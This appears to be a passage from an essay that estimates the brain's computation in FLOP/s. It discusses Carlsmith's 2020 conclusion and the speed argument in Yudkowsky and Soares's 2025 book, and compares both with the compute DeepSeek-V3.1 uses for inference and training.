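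Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this thought it very unlikely, mainly because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A single cortical spike uses about 6e10 kT. Engineers trying to build computers that erase almost no information need parts that waste very little energy, whereas neurons are warm, wet and large. Christiano was confident that the brain uses at least ten ATP molecules for anything as useful as a FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second, which would put the limit at 2e19 FLOP/s. This limit is a judgement about biology, not a consequence of Landauer's principle, but it is based partly on measurable energy use.

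The limit also implies that a brain can't perform 1e25 irreversible operations per second, let alone 1e43. The numbers in the bottom half of the table are instead the FLOPs a computer would need to calculate how the brain's molecules move.

### Carlsmith's judgement in 2020

In September 2020, Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s would be required at below 10%.

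He gave most weight to the estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, which run from 1e13 to 1e17. He found the reasons for going below that range more persuasive than those for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be excessive. Evolution also had to work with cells and could never redesign the brain from scratch, so a more efficient machine may be possible. He acknowledged that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

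Both halves of the conclusion are about doing the brain's tasks by any method, so someone could accept 1e15 and still believe that a faithful model of the cortex needs 1e20.

Even in 2020, computing power at this level was easy to buy. Ten V100 graphics processors together perform 1e15 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, performs 4e17. Enough memory is harder to get. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each of 1e15 connections between neurons, or 8,000 terabytes, which would fill 250,000 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors. They name memory and the speed of connections between processors, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

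### Ten thousand times faster?

An estimate in FLOP/s tells us how much work a machine has to do each second. It doesn't tell us how fast the machine could think, because many processors can share the work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about speed. They argue that even if one spike were worth 1,000 transistor operations, a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person thinks. The calculation behind this seems to be

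$$\frac{10^9\ \text{steps per second}}{1{,}000\ \text{steps per spike}} \div 100\ \text{spikes per second} = 10{,}000$$

Here 1e9 is the clock rate of a modest chip, and 100 spikes per second is the rate of an unusually fast neuron.

Some readers thought this was a serious mistake. A spike reaches at least 1,000 synapses, and the lowest common estimate is one FLOP for each. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 NAND gates, or 20,000 transistors. On that basis, a single spike is equivalent to the activity of about 20 million transistors, and one critic wouldn't rule out billions.

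The critics are right about the amount of work, but only steps that have to wait for one another count against the speed limit. Adding 1,000 inputs one after another takes 999 additions. A chip with enough adders can instead add the inputs in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. If each round takes eight clock cycles, the whole sum takes 80, well under the 1,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares allow. The book would have been clearer if it had said "clock cycles" instead of "transistor operations".

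A commenter who sided with the critics tried a calculation for 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others. He treated one round of spikes as 700 billion FLOPs and found that an H100, a graphics processor from 2022, would need about a millisecond, or a million clock cycles. This is too high by a factor of 7,000. One round multiplies a table of 7,000 by 7,000 weights by a single list of 7,000 activities:

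$$2 \times 7{,}000^2 \approx 10^8\ \text{FLOPs}$$

The commenter's figure is for multiplying two such tables together, which would update the network 7,000 times. At the speed he assumed, one update takes about 140 cycles of arithmetic.

Fetching the weights takes longer than multiplying them. At two bytes each, they fill about 100 megabytes, and the H100's main memory delivers a little over 3 trillion bytes per second, so reading them once takes about 30 microseconds. The fast neurons in the book spike every 10 milliseconds, so this chip would run the network about 300 times faster than the biological neurons, rather than 10,000 times. Engineers could speed it up by spreading the weights over many chips that store them next to the arithmetic circuits. The commenter's calculation was wrong, but he had reason to suspect that current hardware would fall short.

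The choice of essential function also affects speed somewhat, because it determines how often the model must update. The figure of 10,000 holds if nothing important happens between the spikes of a neuron that fires every 10 milliseconds. If a model has to update every millisecond, and each update takes 1,000 cycles, the machine is only 1,000 times faster than a brain. Simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond. Even if these had to run one after another, at eight cycles each, a one-gigahertz chip would still run about 100 times faster than the cell.

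The seven-layer network that imitates the rat cell is an especially clear example of how a model can need a lot of arithmetic and still run fast. It needs about 15,000 times as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, but most of that can happen in parallel. Adding up the inputs in pairs takes about 800 cycles across all seven layers for each millisecond simulated. With unlimited hardware, the network could run more than 1,000 times faster than the rat cell.

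Total work matters because hardware is limited. A brain that needs 1e15 FLOP/s in real time needs 1e19 to run 10,000 times faster, or 100,000 V100s. One that needs 1e17 in real time would take 10 million V100s at that speed, and one that needs 2e21 would take 200 billion. The processors also have to exchange signals quickly enough. Signals in wires travel at more than half the speed of light, compared with about 100 metres per second in fast nerve fibres. At 10,000 times normal speed, 10 milliseconds of brain time pass in one microsecond, during which a signal can travel about 150 metres of wire. That is enough to cross a large building, but switches and memory add further delays.

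The book's argument is sound as a claim about how fast each step could be. Whether a machine would think 10,000 times faster also depends on how much total work a brain does and on whether software can reach the same thought in a similar number of steps.

### What present AI systems add

When Carlsmith reached his conclusion, no machine did a broad range of intellectual work well. Language models now do, and for some of them we can calculate the computing power directly. DeepSeek-V3.1, which a Chinese company released in 2025 with its weights open to anyone, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each parameter in use takes about two FLOPs. At an output speed of 50 tokens per second, a typical rate for a model of this size, the model needs

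$$2 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times 50 \approx 4\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

This figure leaves out the computation for comparing each token with earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. It is less than half the low end of Carlsmith's range and roughly a five-hundred-millionth of 2e21.

With this much computation, the model writes and corrects programs, translates, solves math competition problems and answers advanced questions in most sciences, often faster than a specialist could. Stronger models have since appeared, but their developers often don't publish the figures this calculation needs. If a human brain uses 1e21 FLOP/s, then either it does these tasks very inefficiently or most of its computation serves some other purpose.

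This is evidence about the least restrictive of the four meanings of "equivalent to the brain", the one that allows any method. We can learn almost nothing from it about what neurons compute. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which a computer can do in one FLOP but a person needs a great many spikes to do. That doesn't show that the person's neurons are simple. A language model has no parts that correspond to particular neurons, so its success is compatible with every description of a neuron in the table.

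The comparison also depends on how people use a model. They often run it many times at once, or have several copies work on parts of a problem. A hundred copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 would use 4e14 FLOP/s, and 1,000 would use 4e15, which is within Carlsmith's range. Letting a model reason at length increases the total computation but not the rate. If it writes 50,000 tokens before answering a hard question, it performs about 4e15 FLOPs in total, as many as a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in four seconds.

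Training takes vastly more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used about 1e10 FLOPs to classify one picture and about 1e19 to learn how. For a language model, training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1 learns from 15 trillion tokens, a usual amount:

$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) \approx 3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

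A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform about 1e24 FLOP in 30 years. Training the model took about three times as much computation, so the model's advantage disappears if we count learning. At 1e21 FLOP/s, the brain would perform 1e30 FLOP over the same period, hundreds of thousands of times more than the model's training took. Neither comparison accounts for what the person inherited from evolution, or for developers being able to copy a trained model as often as they like.

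The abilities that models still lack matter most for the claim that a little computation is enough. DeepSeek-V3.1 works with text. It doesn't see or control a body, and controlling a body occupies a large part of a human brain. Its weights also stay fixed while people use it, so it can use what it reads in a conversation but doesn't gradually get better at a job as a new employee would.

Letting the model adjust its weights after every token would only triple the arithmetic, to about 1e13 FLOP/s. But present training methods need far more examples than a person gets. Someone who took in ten tokens a second through every waking hour for 30 years would reach about 6 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens in the example. Brains may learn from so little because they do far more computation on each experience, which would favour the higher estimates. Or they may use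 a better learning method, which might need hardly any more computing power than the models already use.
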